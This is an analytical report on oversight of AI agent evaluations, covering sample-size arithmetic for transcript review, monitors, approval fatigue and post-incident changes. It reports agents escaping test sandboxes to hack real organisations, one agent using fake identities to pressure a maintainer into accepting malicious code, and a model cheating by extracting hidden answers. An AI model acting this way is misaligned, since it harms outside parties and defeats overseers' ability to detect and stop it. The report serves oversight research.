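The people who ran these tests wrongly assumed that the sandbox was sealed. A transcript can look harmless to a reader who makes the same assumption, because the model's task is to attack a fictional company. According to Anthropic, as quoted in a congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office, one of the models, Mythos 5, recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

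The letter adds that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, because the review followed a competitor's disclosure. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

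Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for evidence that models had reached the internet. If each incident took place in a single run, reviewers would have had to read about 89,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. A targeted search needs far less reading, but someone first has to know what to look for. A simpler precaution is to try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each test begins.

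### How many transcripts to read

UK AISI's incident was much smaller, so it shows more clearly what reading a sample can achieve. In late July, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

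The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They then searched all the transcripts with software and had experts read the results. People outside the test had also helped prevent harm. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure environment. The institute admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

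Suppose nobody had received an alert and a reviewer had read 20 of the 122 transcripts at random. If N is the number of runs, K the number with unsanctioned actions and n the number she reads, the chance that her sample includes at least one of the K is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 122 runs, ten affected and 20 read, the result is about 85%. If she recognised the behaviour in only half of the affected transcripts she read, her chance of catching anything would fall to 58%. Her chance of reading the run with the most serious attempt would be only 20 in 122, or 16%.

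She could do better by reading only Mythos 5's runs, but she would have to suspect that model already. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions both came from one run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5, about one in five of its total. A random 20 of its 43 transcripts would include at least one of the nine more than 99% of the time.

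Reviewers have to read many more transcripts to find rarer behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in one run in 1,000, a reviewer needs to read about 3,000 transcripts, by the same 3/n rule that applies to test miles. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours. If she recognises the behaviour only half the time, she needs 6,000 transcripts. UK AISI has analysed 6,390 test transcripts to look for faults in its tests and typical ways in which models fail. Many of those transcripts were dozens of pages long.

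### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Reviewers also have to decide how to treat what they find. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

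| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

One set of runs can produce such different results because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the testers discard the four cheating attempts. In METR's data, discarding the cheating attempts left no results for several of the long tasks most useful for the estimate.

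None of the three methods is clearly correct. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it may not have, because finding a leaked answer to a week-long task may take minutes. Counting it as failure may be too strict, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts works only if the model cheats at random, but it probably cheats more on tasks it can't solve. METR's standard method seems best for judging what the model does within the rules, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

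All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating. METR found it reassuring that this model misbehaved fairly openly, because that suggests OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model appears to cheat much less, it may be more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR says testing before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

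### Combining automated monitors with human review

No team can read every transcript, so software usually scans them all and people read some. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes building a scanner through repeated rounds of design and validation. For example, reviewers might label 200 transcripts by hand, compare their labels with the scanner's, rewrite its instructions and try again on new transcripts. But people are an imperfect standard. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), studying how agents handle sensitive data, warn that human and automated evaluations can be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context.

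Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests and the agent breaks the rules in 100 of them. The scanner flags 90 of the 100, along with 1% of the harmless runs. Reviewers receive 1,089 flagged transcripts, about 8% of which contain a real violation. They confirm the 90 and pass the serious ones to someone with the power to stop the tests.

Reviewers also read a random 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts to look for violations that the scanner missed. The nearly 99,000 unflagged transcripts contain ten violations, so the reviewers have only about a one in four chance of finding any. If they find none, the 3/n rule still allows for up to 99 missed violations, so they can't rule out that the scanner caught fewer than half of all violations.

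Random audits can therefore expose a scanner that misses common problems, but they are poor at measuring how often it misses rare ones. Planted violations measure this more directly, as they do with human reviewers. If a team adds 100 transcripts with known violations and the scanner flags 90, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%. However, people can plant only violations they have thought of.

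Monitors can also work during a run. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. As with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the developer made this claim about a case it already knew. A check on known bad runs also can't show how often the monitor would flag harmless ones, and people who receive mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

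### Asking a person before each risky action

An agent can also pause and ask permission. This works for one agent and an attentive user, but it doesn't scale well. If each of 1,200 agents asked one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, ten people would have to answer questions continuously.

Another problem is approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as the number of requests grows. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, and on most days she sees no sign that she is doing the job badly. The incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI don't show how large this effect is, because the agents worked without asking anyone. The mammography experiment with planted errors is discouraging, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists with only 50 cases to read.

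Having another model answer the easy questions can reduce the number that reach the user. In the "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's coding tool, a second model checks actions that require special permission, and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. The tests behind the Hugging Face incident ran without this reviewer, but OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI tested.

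Researchers can use simulated people to compare different amounts of human involvement. In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on tasks such as coding and airline bookings, varying the simulated person's participation from none to constant. In one example, an agent working alone rebooked a passenger in the wrong cabin without permission. When the agent and the simulated person worked as equal partners, the agent asked about the cabin first and got approval for the change. When the person took the lead, the booking was also correct, but the conversation took 50% more turns.

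Across the benchmark, agents working in equal partnership with a human completed up to 65.4% of the tasks they had failed alone. Giving the human more control brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. Researchers can use simulated people to test hundreds of arrangements cheaply and to check whether an agent asks the right question at the right time. Simulated people are less useful for studying approval fatigue, because they don't get tired unless researchers program them to, which requires first measuring how real people tire.

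### What changed after the incidents

OpenAI's most important change for human oversight may be its new default response to severe alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitor's severe alert is false. Responders can also end experiments, and the company is working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers. This should prevent a repeat of 27 June if people don't become too quick to dismiss alerts as false.

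UK AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and will require staff to justify giving agents internet access. It has also added checks that each task has a legitimate solution. One of Anthropic's new tests, by contrast, deliberately gives the model a misconfigured task with no permitted solution to see what it does. The company says that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. When it resumed testing, it also announced new rules for outside testers and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

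Outside investigators are also getting more access. METR wants independent researchers to be able to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. In November, OpenAI took a step towards this by announcing that four outside organisations would carry out embedded assessments. METR's visits over the summer show why the terms of access matter. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and shared a broader set of 1,196 only after METR pointed out that its data was incomplete.

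OpenAI could still redact any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, but a regulator with a legal right to the records would not have to weigh that risk.
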